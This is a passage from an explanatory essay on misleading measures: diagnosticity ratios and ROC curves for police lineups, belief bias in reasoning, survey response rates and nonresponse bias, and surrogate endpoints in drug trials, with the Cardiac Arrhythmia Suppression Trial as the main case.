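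The diagnosticity ratio is a likelihood ratio, so a juror can use it to judge how far an identification should raise the odds of guilt. It is a poor way to choose between two lineup procedures because the police can raise it under either one by making witnesses more cautious. In *Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis of Eyewitness Memory* (2012), Mickes, Flowe and Wixted used data that Brewer and Wells published in 2006 to show how much the ratio can vary within one simultaneous lineup. With the same witnesses and photographs, it was 9 when they counted every identification of a suspect and 43 when they counted only those made with at least 90 per cent confidence.

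A procedure that lowers both hits and false alarms could thus be on a higher ROC curve, a lower one or the same one. Most studies had reported only one pair of rates from each procedure, which can't distinguish these possibilities. The ratio had this weakness before anyone tried to raise it, but using it to choose reforms favours anything that makes witnesses reluctant to pick anyone. Mickes and colleagues note that several other recommended reforms, such as warning witnesses that the culprit may not be present, also tend to lower both rates, and that researchers had judged them in the same way.

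Mickes and colleagues then measured the curves. Participants watched a video of a man stealing a laptop from an office, saw either a simultaneous or a sequential lineup, and rated their confidence. Among 598 undergraduates, the simultaneous lineup had a reliably higher curve, with an area of 0.13 against 0.09. (These areas are small because an innocent suspect in a fair lineup of six receives at most a sixth of the choices, so only the left-hand part of the curve exists.) Among 631 online participants, the simultaneous curve was again higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. In a third experiment, the innocent suspect looked more like the thief than the fillers did, which some researchers thought would favour the sequential lineup, but the two curves were about the same.

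The online experiment also shows how comparing ratios could have led to the wrong conclusion. Counting every identification, the simultaneous lineup gave 53 per cent hits and 9.8 per cent false alarms, a ratio of 5.4. If the sequential witnesses had made an identification only when they were at least 60 per cent confident, they would have had 35.9 per cent hits and 5.6 per cent false alarms, a ratio of 6.4, and the sequential lineup would have looked better. But counting only the simultaneous identifications made with at least 70 per cent confidence gives 43.2 per cent hits and 5.7 per cent false alarms. Police could therefore have reduced false alarms almost as much, with more hits, by keeping the simultaneous lineup and requiring more confidence.

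None of the ROC studies that Wixted and Mickes reviewed found an advantage for sequential lineups. Some found a reliable advantage for simultaneous lineups, others found no significant difference, and two field studies with police departments were consistent with the laboratory results. This is strong evidence against the old conclusion that sequential lineups are better, but weaker evidence that simultaneous lineups are better.

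Official advice soon changed. The National Academies' *Identifying the Culprit* (2014) called ROC analysis "a positive and promising step". The police chiefs' association dropped its preference for sequential lineups in 2016, and in January 2017 the US Department of Justice told federal investigators that they could use either simultaneous or sequential lineups.

### Belief bias

A similar dispute concerns how people judge arguments. One argument in a 1983 experiment by Evans, Barston and Pollard has the premises that nothing addictive is cheap and that some cigarettes are cheap. Its conclusion is that some addictive things are not cigarettes.

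The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow, because the premises allow every addictive thing to be a cigarette. People still accept invalid arguments with believable conclusions as valid about 70 per cent of the time. Swapping the terms changes the conclusion to "some cigarettes are not addictive things", and people then accept the argument only about 10 per cent of the time, although its logical form is the same. Psychologists call this belief bias.

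Experimenters also found an interaction between validity and believability. The gap between how often people accepted valid and invalid arguments was larger when the conclusions were unbelievable. For about thirty years, researchers took this to mean that people reason more accurately when they don't believe the conclusion, and built theories to explain it. One theory was that people accept a conclusion they like without much thought but examine one they dislike.

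The gap is the hit rate minus the false alarm rate, so it depends on bias as well as accuracy. Suppose people discriminate valid from invalid arguments with a d′ of 1.5, whatever the conclusion. If they accept 10 per cent of invalid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, then by the equations above they will accept 59 per cent of the valid ones, a gap of 49 points. If they accept 70 per cent of invalid arguments with believable conclusions, they will accept 98 per cent of the valid ones, a gap of 28 points. The interaction therefore appears even though accuracy is the same, because people accept so many believable conclusions that the hit rate cannot be much higher than the false alarm rate.

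In 2010 Chad Dubé, Caren Rotello and Evan Heit tested this explanation. In three experiments, participants judged arguments valid or invalid and then rated their confidence. The ROCs from these ratings were curved, so hits minus false alarms was not a sound measure of accuracy. With a measure that fitted the curves, accuracy was about the same for believable and unbelievable conclusions. Participants were more willing to say "valid" when they believed the conclusion.

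Christoph Klauer and David Kellen disputed the shape of the curves. Most earlier experiments had asked only for a "valid" or "invalid" answer, and Klauer and Kellen's reanalysis suggested that the ROC for such answers is a straight line. They also defended an older model that predicts straight lines. If they are right, the bend might come partly from how people use confidence scales, and the old measure would be safer to use than it seemed.

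In 2013 Trippas, Handley and Verde found that believability consistently changed response bias. It also affected accuracy when the arguments were complex, the participants had higher cognitive ability and there was no time limit.

Even a perfectly measured ROC curve can't settle why people accept believable conclusions more often. They may lower their threshold for these conclusions, or all arguments with such conclusions, valid or not, may seem stronger to them. Both changes can raise hits and false alarms by the same amounts and so produce the same curve. In *Belief bias is response bias*, Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2019) compared participants who saw both believable and unbelievable conclusions with participants who saw only one kind. Believability had an equally large effect in both designs, which they take as evidence that people change their threshold.

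The choice of measure can also affect policy. In 2010, Mumpower found that reports of suspected child abuse by teachers, doctors and neighbours in the United States were less accurate, by percent correct, for Black children than for white children. He and McClelland later applied signal detection measures and found that people were considerably more willing to report cases involving Black children. But d′ was higher for Black children in one type of data and only slightly higher for white children in another. Percent correct can't show whether people need training to recognise abuse or persuading to apply the same threshold to every child.

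### Why replication does not help

Both the sequential lineup's higher ratio and the belief-bias interaction were easy to replicate. In *Putting replication in its place*, Heit and Rotello (2018) warn that repeating a study without checking its statistical assumptions can make researchers more confident in a wrong conclusion, a point they had made with Dubé in 2015. Replication protects against sampling error, which varies from study to study, but not against the error from an unsuitable measure, which is in the same direction every time.

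Larger samples can make a researcher more likely to mistake a difference in caution for a difference in discrimination. Suppose two groups both have a d′ of 1.5, but one is lenient and the other cautious, with the same criteria as the first two witnesses in the table. Their expected scores are about 77 and 74 per cent correct. If each group makes 100 independent judgements, half of them about guilty people, a standard test at the 5 per cent level has only about a 7 per cent chance of finding a significant difference. With 1,000 judgements per group the chance is about 26 per cent, and with 10,000 it is about 99 per cent. The test correctly detects a difference in percent correct, but the researcher would be wrong to conclude that one group discriminates better.

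Combining many small studies in a meta-analysis has the same effect as using a larger sample. When laboratories agree, people may also be less likely to look for other explanations, and reviewers may be reluctant to accept a new analysis of an effect that everyone considers established. Rotello, Heit and Dubé estimated that about a fifth of the experiments chosen for the Reproducibility Project, a large effort to repeat published psychology studies, used measures with this kind of problem.

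In 1990 Schooler and Engstler-Schooler reported that describing a culprit in words makes witnesses less likely to identify him later. Thirty-one laboratories repeated the study, and 22 of them ran it again after discovering that the order of the tasks had not matched the original. With more than 4,000 participants in all, both rounds found the effect, though it was smaller than in the first study. But every lineup contained the culprit, so even this large replication measured only hits and not false alarms. Describing a face might weaken memory for it, or it might only make witnesses more cautious. If it only makes them more cautious, their identifications might deserve more trust in court than those of witnesses who gave no description. Including lineups without the culprit would have helped to separate the two explanations.

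### Objections to ROC analysis of lineups

Wells and colleagues, who had long supported the diagnosticity ratio, doubted that ROC curves measure discriminability in lineups at all. A witness can choose the suspect, a filler or nobody, but an ROC analysis combines the last two. Rotello and Chen (2016), in *ROC curve analyses of eyewitness identification decisions*, reply that the diagnosticity ratio does the same. This is a fair answer to anyone who prefers the ratio, but both measures still leave out some evidence. Wixted and Mickes acknowledge that choosing a filler or nobody is slight evidence that the suspect is innocent.

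Wells and colleagues also point out that fillers attract some of the mistaken choices that would otherwise fall on an innocent suspect, which they call filler siphoning. Signal detection theory can be used to calculate the size of this effect. Suppose that a witness picks the most familiar face in a fair lineup of six if it exceeds the threshold. With a d′ of 1.5 and a threshold of 1, the witness would identify about 56 per cent of guilty suspects and 11 per cent of innocent ones. If shown only the suspect, the same witness would identify 69 per cent of guilty suspects and 16 per cent of innocent ones. The ratio of guilty to innocent identifications is higher for the lineup, although the witness's memory and threshold are the same.

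The critics supported their case with data from an experiment by Wetmore and colleagues. Fair lineups had a higher ROC curve than biased ones, in which the suspect stood out, when only choices of an innocent suspect were counted as false alarms. When the critics also counted choices of fillers, the order reversed. Rotello and Chen explain that some fillers in the biased lineups looked little like the culprit, so witnesses could easily tell him apart from them. The second analysis therefore measures how well witnesses distinguish the culprit from everyone else in a lineup, rather than how well they distinguish guilty suspects from innocent ones. The first analysis is more useful to the police, who already know that the fillers are innocent.

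Lampinen objected that ROC curves can differ even when memory does not. In his simulations, single faces gave a higher curve than six-person lineups with the same d′. The figures above show the same effect. At a false alarm rate of 11 per cent, the hit rate would be about 60 per cent for a single face and 56 per cent for a lineup, but at a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, the two differ by only about one percentage point. Rotello and Chen likewise found that the curves were almost the same for false alarm rates up to about 10 per cent, a range that includes the confident identifications that matter most in court. They argue that Lampinen saw a larger gap because he simulated mostly lenient witnesses.

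In a sequential lineup that stops at the first yes, a lenient witness may choose a filler before seeing the culprit. Lowering the witness's threshold for saying yes far enough can therefore reduce the hit rate, which bends the curve back down. The shape of the curve depends on the rules of the lineup as well as on memory.

Kaesler and colleagues dealt with this in 2020 by fitting a separate signal detection model to each procedure. They reanalysed 22 older studies, ran a new experiment with 589 participants and added eight recent studies, for a total of 10,913 participants. None of the three analyses found a significant difference in underlying discriminability, which is how far apart guilty and innocent faces are in a witness's memory. The average difference in d′ was 0.09 in favour of simultaneous lineups, and the median was 0.03. Witnesses were more cautious with sequential lineups in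 the older studies and the new experiment, but not in the recent studies. The individual estimates varied widely, so a small difference in memory remains possible.

### Different measures for policy and theory

Wixted and Mickes had already argued that results like that of Kaesler and colleagues are compatible with the ROC studies that favoured simultaneous lineups. The area under the ROC curve measures how well witnesses using a procedure sort guilty suspects from innocent ones, while underlying discriminability measures only one of the things that determine how well they do this.

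Wixted and Mickes show with invented data that the two measures can rank the two lineups in opposite orders. They gave sequential witnesses a slightly better memory, with a d′ of 1.6 compared with 1.4 for simultaneous witnesses. They also let the sequential witnesses' thresholds vary from one decision to the next, with a standard deviation of 0.75, and kept the simultaneous witnesses' thresholds fixed. Varying thresholds are plausible in a sequential lineup, where a witness may have to make six decisions instead of one. The simultaneous lineup had the higher curve, because the varying thresholds lowered the sequential curve more than the better memory raised it.

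Wixted and Mickes conclude that a police chief should choose the simultaneous lineup in this example. That lineup produces more hits at any false alarm rate within the range tested, whatever the reason. But a psychologist testing a theory about memory should use the estimate of d′, which correctly shows that the sequential witnesses remember better.

The advice to the police chief has limits. The two curves could cross outside the range researchers have tested, and police can benefit from a higher curve only if they can make witnesses, or their own use of the evidence, suitably cautious. Mickes and others have found that instructions to be more or less cautious produce curves similar but not identical to those from confidence ratings. An ROC curve also can't determine how many guilty suspects it is worth missing to protect one innocent person, a choice Wixted and Mickes leave to policymakers.

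Researchers who want to improve lineups still need to know why one curve is higher. Wixted and Mickes had proposed that seeing all the faces together improves discriminability by helping witnesses ignore features that everyone in the lineup shares, such as hair colour. Smith, Wells and colleagues suggested instead that variation in witnesses' thresholds harms performance less in simultaneous lineups. When Wixted and Mickes simulated the second theory with a d′ of 1.4 for every procedure, moderate variation in the threshold made little difference to the ranking, but extreme variation put the simultaneous lineup ahead. Both theories can therefore explain a higher simultaneous curve, so researchers can't tell from the curve alone which is correct.

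Kaesler and colleagues found no clear difference in their models, which counts against the first theory, but they point out that other differences between the procedures might hide a benefit from comparing faces. In 2020 Colloff and Wixted tested that benefit more directly by showing witnesses a suspect either alone or beside five fillers whom the witnesses could not choose, so everyone made a yes-or-no decision about one face. Witnesses who could see the fillers were better at distinguishing guilty suspects from innocent ones.

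## Response rates in surveys

A survey estimates something about a large population, such as how many people smoke, by questioning a small part of it. Polling firms and statistical agencies often choose people at random, because a random sample of a thousand can describe a whole country fairly accurately. But some of those chosen never pick up the phone, and others refuse to take part. The response rate is the share who take part. In telephone polls by the Pew Research Center, an American research organisation, it fell from 37 per cent in 1996 to 9 per cent in 2014.

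Apart from sample size, the response rate has probably been the most widely accepted sign of a survey's quality. Random selection gives everyone a known chance of being in the sample. Once people can decline, their chance of being in the data also depends on how likely they are to respond, which nobody knows. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse Bias* (2013) attributes the response rate's popularity to this, since the rate indicates how much of the random design remains. *Issues Facing the Field* (Groves, Brick and colleagues, 2008) notes that the rate is also a single number and needs no complicated statistics. Sponsors and journals set minimum rates, and the US government requires its agencies to check a survey for bias if they expect less than 80 per cent of people to respond.

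### Nonresponse bias

Nonresponse bias is the error that arises when the people who respond differ systematically from those who don't. Let y be 1 for someone who would answer yes to a question and 0 for someone who would answer no. Let p be the person's response propensity, which is the probability that they respond if asked. In a large sample,

bias ≈ (covariance of p and y) / (average p)

The covariance is the average of p × y minus the product of the averages of p and y. It is positive if people who would say yes are more likely to respond, and zero if p and y are uncorrelated. The average of p is the expected response rate.

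Suppose half the population would say yes. The table compares a survey without any incentive to respond with two surveys that offer one.

| Incentive | p if yes | p if no | Response rate | Estimated share of yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10% | 50% |
| One that attracts only people who would say yes | 0.5 | 0.1 | 30% | 83% |
| One that attracts everyone equally | 0.3 | 0.3 | 30% | 50% |

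With the selective incentive, the average of p × y is 0.25, and the product of the two averages is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The covariance is therefore 0.10, and dividing it by 0.3 gives a bias of 33 percentage points. This incentive tripled the response rate but made a correct estimate badly wrong. The other incentive also raised the response rate to 30 per cent, but the estimate stayed correct. A researcher who knew only the response rate could not tell these two surveys apart.

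Bias can also vary between questions in the same survey. If left-handed people are equally common among those who would agree to take part and those who would refuse, even the survey with the selective incentive will correctly estimate the share of people who are left-handed.

### Why respondents differ

In 2006 Robert Groves, an American survey researcher, described several causal models of how people's answers might be related to whether they respond. The two may have separate causes. Someone might miss an interviewer's call because she is on holiday, which has little to do with what she would say about her religion. The two may also share a cause, such as a sense of civic duty that leads people both to volunteer and to answer surveys. Or the answer may itself affect whether someone responds, as when people are too ill to take part in a health survey. A Belgian health survey with a response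 rate of 61 per cent gave an estimate of poor health 19 per cent lower than that of the census, which had a response rate of over 96 per cent.

The cause of nonresponse bias affects whether researchers can correct it by weighting, which means counting respondents from underrepresented groups more heavily. In a 2005 American survey on adult education, women were more likely to respond than men, and weighting by sex corrected the bias. Volunteering is harder to correct for. In 2009 Abraham, Helms and Presser found that volunteers were more likely to respond to surveys than other people in the same demographic groups, so weighting by those groups could not remove the bias. Falling response rates have probably made volunteers a growing share of respondents, which may explain why surveys did not show volunteering declining along with other forms of community involvement.

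### Response rates and measured errors

To measure nonresponse bias, researchers need information about the people who didn't respond. They can get it from official records or a short screening interview, or by persuading some of those people to answer later. Groves (2006) found little or no relationship between nonresponse rates and the bias measured in these ways. Groves and Peytcheva (2008), in *The impact of nonresponse rates on nonresponse bias*, then analysed 959 estimates from 59 studies. Brick and Tourangeau (2018), in *Responsive Designs to Reduce Nonresponse Bias*, put the correlation between response rate and the size of the bias in these data at −0.19, so the response rate explains less than 4 per cent of the variation.

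Pew's telephone polls show how much bias can vary between questions. Keeter, Hatley and colleagues, in *What Low Response Rates Mean for Telephone Surveys*, compared the polls with government-funded surveys that had response rates of about 60 per cent or more. On 13 questions about demographics, lifestyle and health, the average difference was 2.7 percentage points in 2016, when about 9 per cent of people responded to the polls, and 2.8 in 2012. Over a quarter of a century, the polls' estimates of the share of Democrats differed by an average of 1.4 points from those of the General Social Survey, a long-running interview survey. But 46 per cent of people in the telephone survey said they had worked with their neighbours to solve a problem, compared with 8 per cent in the government survey.

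Some of that gap may have other causes, because the benchmarks are also surveys and people may exaggerate their good deeds to an interviewer. But Keeter and colleagues think nonresponse is the likely explanation, given what Abraham's group found about volunteers. Keeter and colleagues also found that the polls overestimated voter registration by about as much in 1996 as in 2014, although the response rate had fallen by three-quarters.

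In an earlier experiment, Pew compared its usual five-day poll, which had a response rate of 25 per cent, with a longer, more rigorous poll that reached 50 per cent. The results were statistically indistinguishable on 77 of 84 questions and differed by 4 to 8 points on the other seven. This suggests that the extra effort made little difference to the results, but it doesn't show that either poll was accurate. The more rigorous poll still missed half of the people sampled, and both polls could have overrepresented volunteers.

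### What response rates can still show

A high response rate limits how large the bias can be. *The Hidden 25 Percent*, an analysis of nonresponse in the 1980 General Social Survey, gives an example in which 75 per cent of people respond and half of the respondents are women. The true share of women would be 37.5 per cent if none of the nonrespondents were women and 62.5 per cent if all of them were. With a response rate of 98 per cent, the same calculation gives a range of 49 to 51 per cent, which is narrow enough for most purposes. At the rates most polls now achieve, the range is too wide to be of much use. With a response rate of 9 per cent, for example, it runs from 4.5 to 95.5 per cent.

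The response rate may also predict bias better than the early studies suggested. Brick and Tourangeau (2017), in *Responsive Survey Designs for Reducing Nonresponse Bias*, reanalysed the data from the 59 studies and argue that higher response rates can reduce bias on average across a survey's estimates. One reason is that the bias formula divides by the average propensity. Suppose that more persistent interviewers raise everyone's propensity by 0.4 in the survey with the selective incentive. The response rate rises from 30 to 70 per cent and the covariance stays the same, so the estimate falls from 83 to 64 per cent, much closer to the truth.

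When Brick and Tourangeau averaged the biases within each study, the correlation with the response rate was −0.26 with all studies weighted equally, and about −0.4 when studies with more estimates or larger samples got more weight. The relationship is thus stronger between surveys than between questions within a survey. They also found that differences between studies accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in bias, so even a perfect indicator for whole surveys would miss the rest. *Response Rates and Responsive Design*, a survey methodologist's blog post, quotes their conclusion that response rates are "far from irrelevant" and recommends using other indicators alongside them.

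The National Research Council warns that trying to raise the response rate can lead interviewers to pursue whoever seems most likely to agree. Those people may resemble earlier respondents, so the rate can rise while the bias stays the same or gets worse. This is proxy failure, but the response rate would be a poor guide to bias even if no manager tried to raise it.

### Large samples

Sample size can be misleading in a similar way. In ordinary random sampling, a larger sample reduces the error due to chance, but it doesn't remove a bias in who responds. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, shows that the error of a simple sample average is always

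ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

Here n people out of a population of N answered, σ is the standard deviation of the answers across the whole population, and ρ is the correlation between whether a person answered and what their answer is or would have been. The formula assumes that the recorded answers are true.

This is an exact version of the bias formula that uses whether each person actually responded instead of their propensity to respond. If the pollster with the selective incentive asked the entire population, ρ would be 0.436, the square root would be 1.528 and σ would be 0.5. Their product is 0.33, the same error as before.

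If everyone selected responds, random selection typically keeps ρ around 1/√N, or about 0.00007 for the roughly 230 million Americans who were eligible to vote in 2016. When people decide for themselves whether to take part, nothing keeps ρ so close to zero. Meng estimated from a large election survey that ρ was about −0.005 for reporting an intention to vote for Donald Trump, so Trump's voters were very slightly less likely to report their preference.

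Even a correlation of −0.005 between answering a poll and supporting Trump can make a very large poll inaccurate. Suppose that 1 per cent of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, answered. If Trump had half the vote, the poll would understate his support by about 2.5 percentage points (0.005 × √99 × 0.5). A simple random sample of only 400 people would be about as accurate. The usual margin of error would be only about 0.06 points, because it accounts for chance but not for bias, so a newspaper that relied on it would be far too confident in the poll's result.

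Nobody can calculate ρ from the sample alone, because everyone in it responded. Meng could estimate it only because the election had revealed the correct result.

Researchers could also compare survey estimates of COVID-19 vaccination with an outside count, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) compiled from state and local reports. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys that asked American adults whether they had received a first dose.

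| Survey | Answers | Where it found people | Error by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | About 250,000 a week | Active Facebook users | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | About 75,000 per round | Households with a known mobile number or email address | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | About 1,000 per round | A panel recruited by post from random addresses | 4.2 points |

The smallest survey was the most accurate, and its 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the CDC figure in 10 of 11 rounds. In April, the Facebook survey was no more accurate than a simple random sample of fewer than ten people. Bradley and colleagues considered errors of up to 10 per cent in the CDC's figures, which would be too small to explain gaps of 14 and 17 points.

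The large surveys' failure is harder to explain because the three surveys differed in several ways at once. The Facebook survey did not weight its answers by education, and it underrepresented people without a college degree, who were less likely to be vaccinated, by nearly 20 percentage points. But the Household Pulse survey did weight by education and race, and was still off by 14 percentage points. Its respondents may have differed from other people of the same education and race.

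The Facebook survey's organisers had intended it mainly for comparing places, groups and periods, and advised caution about its estimates of absolute levels. A constant bias would have left such comparisons sound, but the error grew from a few percentage points in January to 17 in May, so the survey also exaggerated the increase in vaccination. Its ranking of the states agreed only weakly with the CDC's in March, with a rank correlation of 0.31, though the correlation rose to 0.78 by May.

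The problem also appeared outside the United States. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two surveys in India, one with a median of 25,000 respondents and the other with 2,700. The larger survey overestimated first doses by 37 points on average and the smaller one by 14. In October 2025, *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys with a benchmark for vaccination among adults under 60. The median error was 9.8 points, and 24 of the surveys significantly overestimated vaccination.

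### Better ways to detect bias

Representativeness indicators, or R-indicators, measure how much response propensities vary between people. A common version is

R = 1 − 2 × (standard deviation of p)

If everyone is equally likely to respond, R is 1, whatever the response rate. In the survey with the selective incentive, the propensities are 0.5 and 0.1, so their standard deviation is 0.2 and R is 0.6. R therefore distinguishes this survey from the one with equal propensities, although both have a response rate of 30 per cent.

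Researchers don't know each person's propensity, so they estimate it from characteristics they know for everyone in the sample, such as age and region. If people who would say yes and people who would say no have the same mix of ages and regions, all the estimated propensities will be about 0.3 and R will be close to 1, even though the survey is off by 33 points. R-indicators can help managers decide which groups to pursue while a survey is still running, but a high value is reassuring only if the known characteristics are closely related to the answers.

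A follow-up survey of nonrespondents can measure the difference more directly. Suppose that the pollster with the selective incentive originally chose 10,000 people. About 3,000 responded, of whom 2,500 said yes. Of the 7,000 who did not respond, 2,500 would also have said yes, which is about 36 per cent. The pollster now picks 200 of them at random and persuades all of them to answer. Combining the two groups in proportion to their true sizes gives

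0.3 × 83% + 0.7 × 36% ≈ 50%

This estimate has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so 200 well-chosen interviews have corrected an error of 33 points in a survey of 3,000. But getting everyone to answer is unrealistic. The National Research Council notes that follow-up surveys also need high response rates, which are expensive to achieve. If only people who would say yes agree to the second interview, the follow-up will make the estimate worse.

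Researchers can sometimes avoid a second interview by linking the sample to existing records. Brick and Tourangeau describe a study from 2010 in which records showed that 43.7 per cent of the 2,689 people in the sample had voted, compared with 57 per cent of the 904 who responded. People lying about voting could not explain this 13-point difference, because the researchers used records for both the full sample and the respondents. The bias was similar for telephone and postal surveys, so changing the method of contact would not have reduced it much.

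Keeter and colleagues matched a commercial database of American voters to the 40,182 working telephone numbers that Pew had called for one poll. People who responded were more likely to be regular voters than people who didn't, but the two groups differed little in party affiliation. This comparison is better evidence about political bias than the poll's response rate. But records rarely include opinions, and Brick and Tourangeau point out that suitable data are often unavailable for the questions with the worst bias, such as those about volunteering.

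Online surveys have a further problem because people can now have a language model fill in the questionnaire. Suppose that a firm invites 1,000 people to a paid survey and 100 answer honestly, half of them answering yes. Another 200 collect the payment by submitting a model's answers, 80 per cent of which are yes. The apparent response rate rises from 10 to 30 per cent, and the estimated share of people who would answer yes rises from 50 to 70 per cent. An R-indicator might improve if the 200 come from groups that seldom respond. Linking the sample to records could reveal false answers to factual questions, but to check opinions the firm would probably have to interview some of the supposed respondents in person.

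## Tumour shrinkage and other surrogate endpoints in drug trials

It can take thousands of patients and many years to find out whether patients who take a new drug live longer or feel better than those who don't. Researchers therefore often measure something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure or the size of a tumour, which they call a surrogate endpoint. Fleming and DeMets (1996), in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*, use Robert Temple's definition of a surrogate as a laboratory measurement or physical sign that stands in for a direct measure of "how a patient feels, functions or survives".

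Surrogate endpoints can greatly reduce the number of participants a trial needs. One trial tested whether the drug finasteride prevents prostate cancer. Counting deaths or cancers with symptoms could have required more than 50,000 men, and counting cancers found by biopsy cut that number to about a third. But about 30 per cent of men over 50 have a prostate cancer that causes no symptoms, and fewer than 3 per cent develop a fatal one. Finasteride could therefore reduce the number of positive biopsies without helping anyone live longer.

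### Prentice's criteria

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict standard for surrogates. Let Z be the treatment a patient receives, S the surrogate and T the true outcome, such as death. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, required that a test of whether the treatment affects S should also be a valid test of whether it affects T. In symbols,

P(S | Z) = P(S) if and only if P(T | Z) = P(T)

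This means that the treatment leaves the surrogate unchanged exactly when it leaves the outcome unchanged. Researchers usually try to establish this through two conditions:

P(T | S) ≠ P(T)

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

The first condition is that the surrogate helps predict the outcome. The second is that once we know a patient's surrogate value, also knowing which treatment the patient received does not improve the prediction. When both conditions hold, the surrogate captures the whole effect of the treatment on the outcome.

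If the second condition holds, the death rate under a treatment depends only on how many patients have each surrogate value, so a treatment that doesn't change those numbers can't change the death rate. But a treatment can change those numbers without changing the death rate, as *Does the Prentice criterion validate surrogate endpoints?* explains. Suppose that 2 per cent of people with normal blood pressure die, and 6 per cent of people whose pressure is too high or too low. A drug that moves everyone from too high to too low has a huge effect on blood pressure and none on deaths, although both conditions hold. Molenberghs (2002) notes that the conditions are equivalent to Prentice's definition only when the endpoints are binary (have just two possible values).

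Fleming and DeMets point out that the first condition is usually easy to verify, but the second is not. To check the second, researchers need a trial that records the true outcome under both treatments, and they use surrogate endpoints to avoid running such a trial.

### Correlations between patients

Many proposed surrogates satisfy only the first condition. The following invented trial shows how such a surrogate can mislead. Each group has 1,000 patients, all with frequent extra heartbeats at the start.

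| Group | Extra beats stop | Deaths among these | Extra beats continue | Deaths among these | All deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 200 | 4 (2%) | 800 | 64 (8%) | 68 |
| Drug | 800 | 56 (7%) | 200 | 26 (13%) | 82 |

In both groups, the risk of death is 6 percentage points lower for patients whose extra beats stop. The drug stops the extra beats in four times as many patients as the placebo does. Applying the placebo group's death rates to the drug group would predict 32 deaths, but 82 patients die because the drug also raises every patient's risk by 5 points. The second condition fails because patients with the same surrogate value have different risks in the two groups. Among those whose extra beats stop, the risk is 2 per cent on the placebo and 7 per cent on the drug.

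A drug can also fail to prevent deaths without doing any harm. If a damaged heart causes both the extra beats and the deaths, the two will be correlated, but stopping the beats will not repair the damage or lower the risk of death.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

After a heart attack, many patients have extra beats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. In the 1980s doctors knew that patients with these ventricular arrhythmias were almost four times as likely to die of heart problems, and in particular to die suddenly. They also thought it plausible that an extra beat could set off a fatal disturbance of the heart's rhythm, in which case preventing the extra beats should prevent deaths.

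Three new drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed the extra beats well. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved them for patients with life-threatening or severely symptomatic arrhythmias, and more than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took them. No trial had yet tested whether they reduced deaths. Beta blockers, an older type of heart drug, reduced deaths after a heart attack, but nobody knew whether they did so by suppressing arrhythmias.

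The US government's heart institute set out to test the idea, starting with a pilot study of 500 patients to find drugs that suppressed the extra beats. The full trial, CAST, began in June 1987 at 27 centres, which planned to enrol 4,400 patients, according to the trial register kept by Veeva. According to the institute's summary, *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, patients had to have had a heart attack and at least six extra beats an hour, with few or no symptoms from them. Their hearts also had to pump out a reduced share of the blood in the main chamber with each beat.

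In the first stage, every patient tried the drugs knowing which one they were taking. Only those who tolerated a drug that removed at least 80 per cent of their extra beats and at least 90 per cent of their short runs of rapid beats went on to the main trial. The researchers then randomly assigned them to that drug or a matching placebo, and neither the patients nor their doctors knew which. By the end of March 1989, 2,309 patients had entered the first stage and 1,727 of them (75 per cent) had passed it.

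In April 1989, the researchers stopped giving encainide and flecainide because too many patients were dying. The *Preliminary report* (1989) counted 56 deaths among 730 patients on these drugs and 22 among 725 on placebo. The final count, summarised in NEJM Journal Watch (1991), covered an average of ten months.

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
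|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes unrelated to the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

Patients on the drugs were thus more than twice as likely to die, and most of the additional deaths were from arrhythmia, which the drugs were meant to prevent. Failure to control extra beats is unlikely to explain these deaths, because the trial admitted only patients in whom the drugs had controlled them. Counting nonfatal events would not have revealed the danger, because fainting, heart failure, new heart attacks and several other nonfatal problems were about equally common in both groups.

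The trial continued with moricizine under a new protocol, CAST-II. In the original design, any patient who died while first trying a drug never entered the comparison. CAST-II gave some patients a placebo during that early period too, and found that moricizine caused excess deaths from heart problems in the first two weeks. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) reports that the researchers stopped CAST-II early because of these deaths and because moricizine had little chance of showing a long-term benefit.

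The investigators did not know why encainide and flecainide had killed patients. Both drugs block the channels that let sodium into heart cells, and the heart needs this sodium to carry its electrical signals. A later review, *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias*, attributes the deaths to poor blood supply and scarring in the patients' hearts, at a time when doctors reopened or bypassed blocked arteries less often than they do now. If so, the drugs may be safer in people with different heart problems. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have extended the trial's results to many patients unlike those in it.

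### Why measuring a mechanism was not enough

In the experiments on rats and the studies of eyewitnesses, researchers learned more by measuring something closer to the process that produced the behaviour. CAST shows that this isn't a general rule. The count of deaths gave the right answer, even though it contains no information about how anyone died and extra beats were much closer to the supposed mechanism.

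The case for the drugs was that they reduce extra heartbeats and that fewer extra beats mean fewer deaths. Heart recordings tested the first claim very well, but they could not test the second or detect anything else the drugs did. A drug that suppresses extra beats would pass the recording test whether it saved lives or killed people, so a good recording has a likelihood ratio of about 1 between those two possibilities. Choosing drugs for how strongly they suppressed extra beats therefore did nothing to screen out dangerous ones.

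Philosophers of medicine usually take the case to show that statistical evidence from trials is better than evidence about mechanisms. But according to *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, Bennett Holman argues that the case is not a fair contest between the two kinds of evidence, because the drug industry's financial interests had badly biased the research. Even if he is right, unbiased research that measured only the extra heartbeats would still not have shown the effect on deaths.

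Fleming and DeMets describe four ways in which a surrogate can fail:

- The surrogate is a sign of the disease but plays no part in causing the outcome.
- The disease harms patients by several routes, and the drug affects only the one that runs through the surrogate.
- The drug helps by a route that bypasses the surrogate.
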